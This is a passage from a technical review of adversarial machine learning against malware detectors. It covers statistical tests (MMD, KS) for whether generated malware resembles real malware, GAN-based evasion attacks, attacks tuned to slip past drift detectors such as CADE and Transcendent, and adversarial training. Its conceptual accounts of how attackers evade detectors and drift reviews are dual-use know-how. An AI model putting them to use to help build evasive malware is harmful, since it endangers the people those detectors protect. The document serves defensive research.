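The mechanism behind the failure could still apply, because ordinary apps can differ in so many features that one or two extra changes barely affect the distances a Gaussian kernel uses. Scano and colleagues' attack needed to alter only one feature on average to evade DREBIN. If it were usually the same feature, a test focused on that feature might need only a few samples, as in the worked example, but if it varied from app to app, even a large test might detect no difference. Scano and colleagues' published results include no such test.

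### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Very few recent tests seem to run generated samples and compare them with ordinary malware. Acharya and Zhang (2026) observe in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* that researchers rarely evaluate whether generated samples remain similar to real malware. Their own study compares altered and unaltered Windows malware, but only by the scores a classifier gives to their feature vectors.

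Scores can hide a great deal, because two very different programs can have the same score. They can also make a failed attack look inconspicuous. One of the measures in the study is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, over all thresholds t, between the shares of the two groups that score at or below t:

KS = max over t of |F_altered(t) − F_unaltered(t)|.

With a very strict limit on changes, the basic attack gave a KS of 0.018. KS is the largest difference at any value of t, including the threshold between "benign" and "malicious", so the attack could have raised the share of malware labelled benign by at most 1.8 percentage points. The scores stayed similar because the attack hardly worked. With looser limits, both the success rate and the measured differences increased.

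The tests that run altered programs, such as those by Scano and colleagues and in *Tarallo*, compare each program only with its own original, so they don't show whether the altered program behaves like typical malware. Researchers could test this by recording how generated samples and unrelated ordinary malware behave on the same machines, then comparing the traces using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) or a trained classifier.

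The test would need to use the same machines because Kaya's team found that the same program leaves different traces in a sandbox than on users' computers. Otherwise, it could detect a difference caused by the setting even if the attack had no effect on behaviour.

### Errors that can produce a false answer

Differences in the mix of malware families can look like effects of an attack. Suppose 75% of the ordinary malware but 50% of the generated samples come from a family with a distinctive feature. Even if the attack changed nothing, the squared linear MMD for that feature would be 0.0625, enough for a test with 100 samples per group to reject the hypothesis that both groups come from the same distribution. Researchers can avoid this by shuffling the group labels only within families, or by splitting the malware at random and applying the attack to one half.

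Whether to correct for family mix depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the purpose is to find out what an attack does to individual programs, the generated and real samples should have the same mix of families. But if the generated set is meant to represent the malware now in circulation, a wrong mix of families is a real difference, and the correction would hide it.

The reference malware should come from the same period as the originals, because MMD can also detect changes in malware over time. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* uses MMD for this reason. Measuring how much ordinary malware changes from one year to the next also provides a baseline for the attack's MMD.

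Repackaging an Android app can leave its own traces. The rebuilt app has a new signature, and the tools may reorder files or rewrite parts that the attack never meant to change. If all the generated apps carry the researchers' signature and the reference apps don't, a classifier that can read signatures will separate them perfectly. To prevent this, researchers can take apart and rebuild the reference apps with the same tools, but without the attack. Criminals who repackage other people's apps leave traces too, so the traces are not necessarily unrealistic, but they shouldn't be counted as effects of the attack.

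Features that an attack never changes can make generated samples look more realistic than they are. In the Windows data that Yang and colleagues used, an attacker could safely modify only 17 of the 2,381 features, so the other 2,364 automatically match the originals. For any attack within those limits, over 99% of features would follow the same distribution as in ordinary malware, even if all 17 modified features had values never seen in malware. Averaging the distance over all features has the same problem, since 17 complete mismatches would give an average of only 0.007. Reporting the changed features separately avoids this, as long as the test also covers how they combine with the rest.

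The standard permutation test also assumes that samples are independent. Gao and colleagues found that it raised too many false alarms when a set contained several altered versions of the same image. Malware experiments can create the same problem. Lucas and colleagues, for example, made 200 random variants of each program. Treating 200 variants of one trojan as independent samples would greatly exaggerate the evidence, so a test should keep all versions of a program together when it shuffles the labels. A classifier test should likewise keep each original and its variants together in either the training set or the test set.

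## Can an attack keep its samples statistically close on purpose?

Most of the attacks described so far are designed only to get a benign label, and any resemblance to ordinary malware is a by-product. An attacker could also try to keep the samples statistically close. Researchers have tried this by training networks to imitate real programs and by penalising changes that a statistical test might detect, but in most of these attacks the samples imitate benign software rather than malware.

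### What a generative network learns to imitate

Surveys give conflicting accounts of what generative attacks imitate. *Adversarial Patterns* describes a generator that learns to mimic the distribution of malware, while *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes one that can learn the distribution of benign samples. Readers can tell which account fits a given attack from its training data.

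In a standard generative adversarial network (GAN), researchers train two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those samples from real ones. If the real samples are photographs of faces, the generator gets better at producing faces, because the discriminator classifies those as real.

The generator in MalGAN, the 2017 attack from *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, adds features to the feature vector of a malicious program. A substitute detector, which learns to copy the verdicts of the detector under attack, replaces the discriminator of a standard GAN. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), the substitute is trained on generated malware and a separate set of benign programs. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025), which presents a successor with an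 additional detector network, explains that training uses the labels assigned by the detector under attack, not the true labels. Generated malware that evades the detector is therefore labelled benign.

Unaltered malware is missing from this training data, so the generator gains nothing by producing vectors that look like ordinary malware. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *MalFox*, write the generator's goal as minimising

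E[log D(G(m, z))],

where m is a malware vector, z is random noise, G(m, z) is the altered malware, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it is malicious. Malware enters this formula only as the starting point. MalGAN's samples keep the features of their originals, because the generator can only add features, but that ties each sample to one program and doesn't make the group typical of malware.

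The MalGAN paper argues that malware authors benefit from controlling the distribution of their samples through the generator's weights, because they can change it by retraining whenever the detector catches up. If the distribution of ordinary malware stays the same meanwhile, at most one of these different distributions can match it.

Zhong and colleagues point out a different weakness in earlier GAN attacks, which add function names to a feature vector without adding the functions to the program. Their attack, MalFox, produces altered Windows files and gets its labels from VirusTotal, where they report an average evasion rate of 56.2% against 82 engines. This makes MalFox more practical, but its discriminator still learns to separate generated malware from benign programs, so its training does no more than MalGAN's to make the samples resemble ordinary malware.

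At least one GAN attack is designed to evade a defence against unusual samples. MalGAN works less well if the defender adds a filter for adversarial samples, which this literature calls a firewall. *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning in Network Security* (2019) describes an attack on Android malware detectors that uses two discriminators, one for the detector and one for the firewall. Its generator has to produce samples that look benign to the detector and unaltered to the firewall. This could bring the samples closer to real programs, but only in the respects that the firewall checks.

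### When the discriminator does receive malware

Other researchers train GANs on malware itself, usually to enlarge small datasets. They often convert each file into an image to use networks designed for pictures. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Malware Detection* (2023) states that such networks can generate new samples of malware families. This training does push the generator to match the distribution of malware, because the discriminator compares its output with real malware.

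Tests suggest that attempts to do this fail. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Image-Based Malware Classification* (2022) describes a support vector machine trained to separate 10,000 generated malware images from 10,000 real ones. Its accuracy was between 99% and 100%, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.98. The result was the same for two other kinds of GAN and for a representation based on n-grams instead of colours. Nagaraju and Stamp had already found in *Auxiliary-Classifier GAN for Malware Analysis* (2021) that models could distinguish their generated images from real ones, although the two often looked very similar. They concluded that the images "do not rise to the level of deep fake malware images".

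These networks are old, and the 2022 experiments trained the most demanding one only briefly. The conversion to images used at most 256 colours, which may have given the classifier an easy clue that has little to do with malware. A newer generator might do better. Still, if a GAN trained to match the distribution of malware fails to do so, an attack that never compares its output with ordinary malware is unlikely to match it by accident.

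Researchers seldom check whether adversarial samples stay statistically close to real malware. According to *Phantomware* (October 2026), evaluations of the leading adversarial generators have considered only whether the samples evade detectors. Phantomware generates vectors meant to approximate the distribution of small malware families, and the paper states that these vectors do not correspond to real malware samples.

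### Matching natural data at every layer

The statistical indistinguishability attack makes closeness an explicit goal. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, developed it for images. (This is a separate study from the 2024 comparison of sandboxes and endpoints.) The attack alters a whole batch of images together and minimises

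γ Σᵢ MMDᵢ(guide set, altered batch) + Σⱼ L(xⱼ + δⱼ, tⱼ).

The first sum measures the MMD between the altered batch and a guide set of natural images to which the classifier already gives the target labels. The attack calculates this MMD from the values at each layer i of the classifier, and the weight γ sets how much closeness counts. The second sum is small when the classifier gives each altered image, xⱼ + δⱼ, its target label tⱼ.

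The attack had to match every layer to evade detection. When it matched only the layer just before the output, the improved MMD test by Gao's team, which uses that layer, detected it in 1% of trials with 100 images, but tests on most earlier layers still detected it in 80% to 100% of trials. When the attack matched all layers, no layer's test detected it in more than 3% of trials, and 97% of the images still received their target label. By comparison, Gao's test detected standard attacks every time with only 30 to 50 images.

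There was a trade-off between evading the classifier and evading the test. The detection rates here are for Gao's test with 300 images:

| Weight on closeness, γ | Images that received the target label | Trials in which the test detected the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

A detection rate of 6% is barely above the 5% false-alarm rate the test allows. But the altered images did not follow exactly the same distribution as natural ones. With 1,000 images for the test and another 1,000 for tuning, the detection rate rose to 78%.

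The team also compared their attack with an older one that makes each image resemble a single natural image at one layer. The older attack can fool detectors that inspect images one at a time, but group tests at most layers detected it in over 60% of trials. Samples that each look normal can therefore still form an unusual group, so an attack has to control the group directly to pass a group test.

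Kaya and colleagues evaded several other kinds of detector without tailoring the attack to them. A trained classifier did no better than MMD at telling groups of altered and natural images apart. A density-based detector, which inspects one image at a time, flagged 95% of natural images when set to catch 95% of altered ones, which is no better than chance. When set to catch 95% of images altered by a standard attack, it flagged 40% of natural ones. The team also altered photographs of Boeing 747s so that a drift test no longer distinguished them from photographs of Boeing 737s.

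Most of these results require full knowledge of the classifier. When the team prepared the images on a substitute network, the real classifier gave only 24% to 46% of them the target label. Tests with 100 images then detected the attack in 84% to 99% of trials at the most revealing layer. A malware author who can't inspect a commercial detector would be in a similar position.

Even at its best, the attack makes altered images indistinguishable from natural ones only in the values that the network computes. The altered images labelled "horse" still show ships, cats and so on, whereas most natural images with that label show horses. The total variation distance between the two groups is therefore close to 1, as it is for Carlini and Wagner's altered digits.

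These experiments did not involve malware. A direct translation to malware would use benign programs as the guide set, because benign is the target label, and the resulting malware would look like benign software at every layer. To make samples look like ordinary malware instead, an attacker would need a guide set of malware that the detector misses, and a good detector misses little. The attack also relies on changing pixel values by at most 3% of their range, and features that can only be 0 or 1 can't change by so small an amount.

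### Penalising changes to malware

Acharya and Zhang tried a version of this idea on malware in April 2026, with malware as the reference. They used BODMAS, a dataset of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows programs, and a neural network that labelled over 95% of unaltered test programs correctly. Starting from a malware vector x, their attack looks for a vector x′ that minimises

L(x′, benign) + α R(x′, x),

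where L is small if the detector labels x′ benign, R is a penalty for departing from the original malware, and α is its weight. They tried three kinds of penalty:

- L2 is the straight-line distance between x′ and x.
- MMD compares a batch of altered vectors with the batch of originals.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. To apply it, they divide each feature by the sum of the program's features. But standardised features can be negative and probabilities can't, so it is unclear what this penalty measures.

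To find out whether the penalties worked, they compared the detector's scores for altered and unaltered malware. One measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which, as explained earlier, caps the rise in the share of malware labelled benign. Acharya and Zhang don't calculate this cap, which gives the third column here:

| Penalty | KS statistic | Largest possible rise in evasion | Measured success rate |
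|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0183 | 1.8 points | 3.10% |
| KL | 0.0159 | 1.6 points | 3.09% |
| L2 | 0.0121 | 1.2 points | 3.09% |
| MMD, polynomial kernel | 0.0453 | 4.5 points | 3.34% |
| MMD, linear kernel | 0.0865 | 8.7 points | 3.71% |

The success rates include malware that the detector would have missed without an attack. Acharya and Zhang don't state how much, but another of their runs gives a lower bound. That run used an L2 penalty and began its search at a random point. Its success rate was 3.08% and its KS statistic only 0.0038, so the attack can have added at most 0.38 percentage points, and the detector must have missed at least 2.70% of the unaltered malware. If every run used the same detector and test malware, the attack without a penalty added at most 0.40 points, and the detector would have missed at least 87% of its successes anyway.

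Low drift in these runs is therefore poor evidence of stealth. Each feature could move by at most 0.0005 standard deviations, which was too little to change many labels, and the L2 penalty made the movement even smaller. Leaving the samples unchanged would have produced no drift and nearly the same success rate.

The MMD results are puzzling because penalizing departures from malware increased the measured drift. This may be because the penalty applies to features and the KS statistic to scores, and a small change in features can produce a larger change in scores. But the effect disappeared when the search began at a random point. The linear MMD penalty then gave a KS statistic of 0.0183, the same as no penalty, so the increase may have come from the search method.

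Acharya and Zhang also let each feature move by up to 0.1 standard deviations. The success rate rose to 72% without a penalty, 58% with MMD and 53% with KL, but stayed at 3% with L2. If the detector misses about 3% of unaltered malware, a success rate of 72% means the KS statistic is at least 0.69, whatever the penalty. An attack can't often evade a good detector and also leave the scores of malware almost unchanged, because evading the detector requires changing the score.

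For these stronger attacks, the paper reports drift as an average population stability index (PSI) of 0.51. The PSI sorts scores into bins and adds up (c − r) ln(c/r), where r and c are the shares of unaltered and altered malware in each bin. With two bins split at the detector's threshold, a rise from 3% to 72% in one bin would give a PSI of about 3, and dividing the bins further could not lower it. Acharya and Zhang presumably used different bins or another calculation, so it is hard to tell from these figures how visible the stronger attacks would be.

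A defender might miss even a large change in malware scores, because measuring it requires knowing which programs are malicious. A monitor that checks all incoming programs checks mostly benign ones. If generated samples make up 1% of the total, they can change the KS statistic for the whole stream by at most 0.01, however unusual they are. An attacker who sends few samples therefore causes little drift, even if the attack doesn't penalize drift.

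### Passing a drift review

Yang and colleagues (August 2026) used a stricter definition of success. The classifier must label the sample benign, and the sample must not be among the 500 most drifted programs in a month's intake, which a human analyst inspects. They assume the analyst recognises and blocks any malware in that group.

| | BODMAS (Windows) | AndroZoo (Android) |
|---|---|---|
| Training programs | 4,741 malicious, 17,565 benign | 4,542 malicious, 40,947 benign |
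| Programs in the month under review | 2,494 malicious, 3,718 benign | 406 malicious, 3,697 benign |
| Share that the analyst inspects | 8% | 12% |

The attacker knows a tenth of the training data and uses it to build substitute models. The attacker then searches for one set of feature changes that works on all malware. These changes either lower the maliciousness score of a substitute classifier or move malware towards the centre of the benign class in a substitute for CADE's network.

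CADE gives a program a score for each class by comparing its distance from the class centre with the median distance for that class, then keeps the lowest score. Suppose, for illustration, that the median distance is 2 for benign programs and 3 for malware, and that CADE's constant b is 1.

| Program | Distance from benign centre | Distance from malware centre | Benign score | Malware score | CADE's score |
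|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After a moderate change | 2.2 | 9 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| After a very large change | 12 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The moderate change makes the malware look like a normal benign program. The very large change moves it far from both classes, and CADE sends it to the analyst even if the classifier labels it benign.

Yang and colleagues found this pattern in both datasets. Against the Android classifier alone, success rose from 72% when the attack could add 50 features to 99% when it could add 500. With CADE in place, overall success could fall as already large changes grew. It fell faster when the attack used a substitute classifier, because that method ignores the distance from the benign centre. The choice of features also mattered. On Android, overall success generally fell when the attack chose 100 rather than 50 of 200 candidate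 features, but could recover when it chose 200 of 1,000.

The table also shows that CADE does not flag typical malware, because it has not drifted. If the classifier mislabelled such a program, the program would pass both checks while looking like ordinary malware. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to samples moving away from the benign centre. Smaller changes may also have an advantage because they leave a sample closer to its original class, but the published results don't separate the two explanations.

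Transcendent judges a program by its distance from a boundary between the classes. For each class, it calculates a p-value, the share of that class's training programs that are no deeper inside the class than the new one. If the classifier labels the program benign, its score is

p(benign) × (1 − p(malware)),

and the analyst receives the programs with the lowest scores. A sample that lies deeper on the benign side than 95% of benign programs, with a malware p-value of 0.02, scores 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93. One just across the boundary, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.01, scores about 0.03. Transcendent therefore flags borderline programs, while a sample that has gone far past every real benign program can get nearly the highest possible score.

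This explains why very large changes could work better against Transcendent than against CADE. Of these large changes, those based on a substitute classifier worked best because they push samples far onto the benign side. Overall, attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the internal values of an ordinary classifier than when it used CADE's network. Similarly, in the image experiments, matching one layer also defeated tests on similar layers but not on dissimilar ones. A drift detector adds more protection if it represents programs differently from the classifier it accompanies.

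Transcendent compares a sample with the class the classifier assigned, so an evasive sample has to look like normal benign software rather than normal malware. The attack on CADE also aims for the benign centre, although CADE's rule doesn't strictly require it. Low drift in this study therefore means that the malware resembles benign programs, whereas Acharya and Zhang tried to keep malware close to its original class.

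Malware can blend in with benign programs as a group without resembling any particular one. The centre of the benign class is an average over browsers, games and everything else, so there may be no real program near it. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) criticises existing attacks for counting any benign verdict as a success, whichever kind of benign software the sample resembles.

Both malware studies alter feature vectors without building programs. Acharya and Zhang let their attack change every feature in BODMAS, but Yang and colleagues consider only 17 of the 2,381 safe to modify. On Android, Yang and colleagues assume that an attacker can add any feature without consequences. The rerun by Scano's team showed that adding code can also add many unwanted features. These unwanted features would matter more here than in an attack on a classifier alone, because each could also move the sample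 away from the benign centre.

An attacker might instead try to change what the detector treats as normal. Yang and colleagues tested this by making the same feature changes to benign programs and adding them, correctly labelled, to the retraining data. On BODMAS, adding 100 of these programs was enough to make the retrained classifier label all malware with those changes as benign. Adding more could backfire against CADE, whose network has to keep programs distinguishable from one another. When there was too little room near the benign centre, the network moved the attacker's samples outwards. In one Android experiment, their average distance from that centre rose from 1.72 to 2.35 as the number of inserted programs grew from 500 to 4,000. On BODMAS, a network of the same size had enough room, and the distance fell.

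## Does training on unrealistic samples protect against realistic ones?

Defenders can use generated samples too, by adding them to a detector's training data with the label "malicious". Researchers call this adversarial training. In its simplest form, the defender runs an attack once, adds the results to the training data and trains the detector again. In the more demanding form, the defender attacks the current detector afresh in every round of training, looking for the detector settings θ that minimise

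E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

Here x is a program's feature vector, y is its true label, L is the detector's error, and S is the set of changes δ that the attack may make. For each program, the detector trains on the change in S that produces the largest error.

The choice of S determines how realistic the training is. If S includes changes that no working program could undergo, training may be wasted on samples that no criminal could send. The detector also gets no training on changes that criminals can make but S leaves out. A small region around each vector, the usual choice for images, can have both faults. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) describes adversarial training as exploring variations outside the distribution of the data, and raises the possibility that this could make a detector less robust in real-world settings.

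Defenders still have a good reason to use unrealistic samples, because they can be generated much faster. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports the running times of several attacks on malware detectors. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that moves a feature vector in small steps towards a benign classification, took 0.002 seconds per sample. AIMED, which alters Windows files and runs them in a sandbox, took 45.3 seconds. At those rates, 1,500 samples take three seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED.

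### A direct test on Windows malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether unrealistic samples, which are easier to produce, could replace realistic ones in training. Their detector was a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote on whether a program is malicious. They used 8,792 malicious and 8,792 benign Windows programs, each described by 24,222 features. Half the benign programs were packed, to make the detector less likely to treat packing itself as a sign of malware.

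AIMED was the realistic attack. It discards altered files that fail a functionality check in the sandbox and keeps varying the others until one evades the detector. The team compared it with three attacks that produce only feature vectors:

- PGD, which follows no rules about what a program can look like. It also needs a smooth score to follow, which a random forest doesn't have, so the team ran it against a separate neural network trained on the same data.
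- MoEvA2, which searches for evasive vectors while obeying rules about the Windows file format and about how features depend on one another.
- U-MoEvA2, the same search without the rules.

The team altered 1,500 malicious programs with each attack and retrained the detector on the results. They then attacked each version of the detector with AIMED, using only test malware that that version caught in unaltered form. The undefended detector caught 1,069 such programs.

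| Samples added to the training data | Samples that obeyed the rules | Accuracy on unaltered programs | AIMED malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| U-MoEvA2 | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

Training on AIMED's own samples cut its success rate from about 24% to 5%. Training on any of the other samples changed the rate by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance with about 1,000 test programs. Detection of AIMED's malware also stayed level when the number of unrealistic samples increased from 1,500 to 6,000.

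The result for MoEvA2 is the most discouraging. All its samples obeyed the rules, but that was evidently not enough to make them useful, and each one took 36 seconds to generate, hardly less than with AIMED.

### Was the lack of realism to blame?

To explain the failure, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions in which the attacks changed the malware. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two attacks change a program in the same direction and 0 when the directions are at right angles. All three feature-space attacks had an average similarity of 0.39 with AIMED.

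They also measured what they call aggressiveness:

aggressiveness = D(x, x′) / D(x, b),

where D is the straight-line distance, x is the original malware, x′ is the altered version, and b is the nearest benign program that the detector labels correctly. A value of 1 means that the attack moved the malware as far as that benign program. The average was 42.26 for AIMED, but only 0.01 to 0.02 for the others.

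The average for AIMED may overstate how far its typical sample moved. The published table gives a standard deviation of 629.34 for MoEvA2 and zero for AIMED. The MoEvA2 figure can't be right, because values that are never negative and average 0.02 can't vary that much in a sample of this size. If 629.34 is actually AIMED's standard deviation, a few extreme samples could account for most of AIMED's average.

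The attacks also changed different features. PGD changed almost all of them, while both versions of MoEvA2 changed only features that describe how often each byte occurs. AIMED changed byte-frequency features and many features that record which system functions a program imports. AIMED changed 266 features in every sample.

The unrealistic samples differed from AIMED's in size, direction and choice of features, as well as in realism, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Allowing PGD larger changes would not have solved the problem, because raising the limit above 0.1 did not move its samples any further. A cleaner test would alter the feature vectors of AIMED's samples just enough for each to break a rule, then retrain the detector on them. If the detector still caught AIMED's malware, the lack of realism would not have been the main problem.

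The 266 features also suggest that training on AIMED's malware may have worked because AIMED leaves the same traces in every file and the detector learned to recognize them. That would help against criminals who use AIMED, but not against others. The malware experiment could not test this explanation because it included no second realistic attack.

### Why the answer was different for botnets and text

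The same team ran similar experiments on two other tasks. One was detecting traffic from a botnet, a network of infected computers under an attacker's control. The realistic attack, FENCE, changes features of the traffic while keeping them consistent with one another. The unrealistic attack was again PGD.

The text task was to classify film reviews, tweets and news articles. The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms, for example "poorly" with "faintly". The unrealistic one, DeepWordBug, misspells words, for example "poorly" as "pKorly". A spelling checker could filter out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful samples, but only 7.31% of TextFooler's.

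The table shows how often the models classified samples from the realistic attack correctly:

| Dataset | No adversarial training | Trained on unrealistic samples | Trained on realistic samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
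| News articles | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |

Training on unrealistic samples therefore gave full protection in botnet detection and some in text classification. For Virut, they were arguably the better choice, because training on PGD's unrealistic samples lowered the detector's AUROC on unaltered traffic only from 0.80 to 0.79, while training on FENCE's realistic ones lowered it to 0.72.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic samples are useful only if they resemble realistic ones in direction, aggressiveness and the features they change. The malware result fits this, but direction and aggressiveness alone don't explain why botnets did better than text. On the tweets, the two attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 and almost equal aggressiveness (0.78 and 0.80), yet the unrealistic samples gave only partial protection. On Neris, the similarity was slightly lower, at 0.88, and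 FENCE was four times as aggressive as PGD, yet the protection was complete. (The team measured text in a model's internal values and traffic in its original features, so the figures may not be fully comparable.)

The features an attack changes seem to explain the protection better than the realism of its samples does. Both botnet attacks made their largest changes to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. A detector that stops relying on that feature is protected from both attacks, whether or not the samples it was trained on were realistic. In the text experiments, DeepWordBug's samples were clustered more tightly than TextFooler's, so training on DeepWordBug's samples left gaps in protection.

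The training methods also differed. For botnets, the team generated new samples throughout training. For malware, they added one fixed set, and they generated the PGD samples against a different model from the one the samples were meant to protect. Some of the difference between the tasks may come from this rather than from malware itself. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes the effectiveness of adversarial training for malware as under-explored. In his doctoral thesis, *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*, Bostani (2025) argues that researchers need to study realism together with other factors, such as the choice of features and the flexibility of the model.

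### Making feature vectors obey the rules

If realistic programs take too many resources to produce, a defender can try to make feature vectors more realistic. One of the rules Dyrmishi and colleagues gave MoEvA2 concerns imported functions. The detector has a yes-or-no feature for each function on a list, and another for the total number of functions a program imports. The rule requires the number of listed functions present to be smaller than the total.

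Suppose a malicious program imports 12 functions, nine of them on the list. An attack on the feature vector turns on five more of the listed functions because they are common in benign software, but leaves the total alone:

| | Original | After the attack | After a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed functions present | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Total functions imported | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Obeys the rule? | Yes | No | Yes |

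No program can import 14 listed functions if it imports only 12 functions in total. A detector trained on the middle vector could learn to recognise it by that impossible combination alone. It would then do very well on the training samples without getting any better at catching malware.

Raising the total to 17 fixes this error, but it doesn't guarantee that the vector matches a program. Adding five imports to a real file would also change its bytes, and therefore the features that record byte frequencies. Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that a sample must pass such a check to be realistic, but their MoEvA2 samples show that passing it can be of little use.

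Writing rules by hand requires knowing both the file format and how the detector computes its features. The alternative is to learn the rules from data by looking for combinations of features that real programs always or never have. Bostani's thesis does this for malware and uses the learned rules to recognise adversarial samples and to generate better ones for training. He argues that working in feature space this way protects more broadly and takes fewer resources than building programs.

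Learning rules is not always practical, however. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe one method for learning yes-or-no rules whose running time grows exponentially with the number of features, and another that handles relationships between only two features at a time. The import rule involves thousands of features.

Learned rules also can't distinguish what is impossible from what nobody has done yet. If all the malware in a collection that uses one function also uses another, the two functions may be technically inseparable, or malware writers may have copied one another's code. In the second case, a rule based on this pattern would keep the defender from training on samples that a criminal could easily make.

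A softer approach favours changes that fit the usual relationships between features, without forbidding any combination outright. In 2021, Erdemir and colleagues proposed shaping the permitted changes by the correlations between features, for example by limiting the Mahalanobis distance of a change instead of its ordinary length. In the earlier example, file size and the number of functions had a correlation of 0.9. With a limit of 1, an attack could raise both by 0.97 standard deviations, but could raise one and lower the other by only 0.22. The training samples would then mostly follow the pattern of real files.

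This helps with tendencies but is poorly suited to strict rules. The vector with 14 listed functions out of 12 is impossible, yet it might depart only slightly from the usual correlation. A determined attacker may also choose an unusual combination because the detector has seen few examples of it.

### Training on altered programs

In principle, building real programs avoids these problems. It also captures side effects, which the estimates for the transplant attack understated. Training a detector on those estimated vectors would have exposed it to much smaller changes than the attack makes.

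The extended journal version of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) adds an evaluation of adversarial training to the original work on transplanted code. Functionality may matter less for adversarial training than for measuring a threat. An app that crashes can have nearly the same static features as one that works, so a broken sample may still help train a detector that never runs the app.

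Adversarial training may not protect against attacks other than those used in training. According to *Phantomware*, the few existing evaluations for malware mostly use the same attacks for training and testing. For example, EXE-scanner, an extra detector trained only on adversarial samples, raised the detection rate from 91% to over 97% on samples from the same attacks that had supplied its training data. *Phantomware* also cites a study by Zainab and colleagues, which found that adversarial training did not consistently protect against different attacks. In the text experiments, however, training on TextFooler's samples also gave considerable protection against PWWS, another attack that replaces words with synonyms.

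Evaluations can at least measure the two kinds of robustness separately. *DeepTrust* describes a benchmark for Android detectors with one track for altered feature vectors and another for altered apps. Good results on only the first track don't show that a detector can handle real files.

### Can generated samples help with new campaigns?

Criminals' next variants may not come from an evasion attack. *Phantomware* tests whether generated samples help a detector recognise new members of a malware family when it has seen only a few. The detector was MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. For each of 57 Windows families, *Phantomware* trained MalConv on five samples of that family and many from the others, then tested it on the family's ten most recent samples. MalConv missed 60 of the 570 test samples, and those 60 came from 23 families.

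The first way to get more training material was to alter the five known samples with existing attacks. The experiment applied 11 techniques to all 285 known samples and continued after the first success to collect several evasive versions of each.

The yield was uneven. The techniques produced 4,336 samples, or 1.383 for each combination of technique and original. Only three of the 11 techniques averaged at least one sample per original. *Phantomware* describes these three as able to produce one for every original, but its own table shows otherwise:

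| Technique | Samples produced | Average per original | Originals with no sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA, shifting sections | 2,443 | 8.571 | 3.5% |
| GAMMA, padding | 677 | 2.375 | 55% |
| GAMMA, adding imports | 288 | 1.010 | 79% |

No technique succeeded on every original, but all 11 failed on only 1.7% of them. Together they produced about 15 samples per original, so the shortage was less severe than the figure of 1.383 suggests. However, one technique produced more than half of the samples, and the counts depend on the limit of 15 or 80 search steps. The experiment didn't check whether the altered files still worked.

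The second way was Phantomware itself, which creates no files. MalConv summarises each program as 128 numbers before deciding on a label. Phantomware selects benign programs whose numbers lie close to the target family or at the edge of the benign group, and shifts them towards the family:

m̃ = g + αΔ.

Here g is the summary of a benign program and m̃ is the generated sample. The vector Δ points from the average of the selected benign programs to the average of the family, with more weight on the numbers that best separate the two groups. The method picks α at random between 0.1 and 1 for each sample. It then retrains only MalConv's last layer on 50 of these samples.

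Two-dimensional plots for one family, Vflooder, show most of the attacks' samples close to the original malware. Phantomware's samples spread over a wider area and extend towards the later Vflooder samples and some of the benign programs. As with the earlier plots, the distances are unreliable. Vflooder was also a favourable choice because Phantomware helped it most.

The detection results for Vflooder support the idea that variety matters more than quantity. MalConv originally detected one of the ten test samples. It detected all ten after training on five samples from a technique that extends the file's header, but only four after training on 49 samples from the section-shifting technique. In the plot, the five samples lay further from the originals than the 49 did. This evidence is at most suggestive, since it comes from ten test samples of one family.

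Phantomware improved detection in 20 of the 23 families and raised the total number of test samples caught from 510 to 558 out of 570. Training on samples from all 11 attacks together did about as well, except in five families where Phantomware did better. Phantomware took about six minutes per family, while the attacks took 655 minutes.

This result is more favourable to unrealistic samples than that of Dyrmishi and colleagues. Phantomware's samples match no program, yet they helped MalConv recognise real malware. The detector also caught 96% of the attacks' evasive files, although this was an easier test than AIMED. Those files were made to evade the original MalConv, and a file counted as evasive once its score fell just below the threshold, so even a small shift in the detector's boundary could have caught many of them.

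The improvement came with more false alarms. MalConv originally flagged fewer than 1% of benign programs, but after training with Phantomware it flagged between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. Training on the attacks' samples raised the rate slightly more on average, and to above 10% for three families. A detector with these rates would not qualify for the Android benchmark that *DeepTrust* describes, which requires a rate below 1%.

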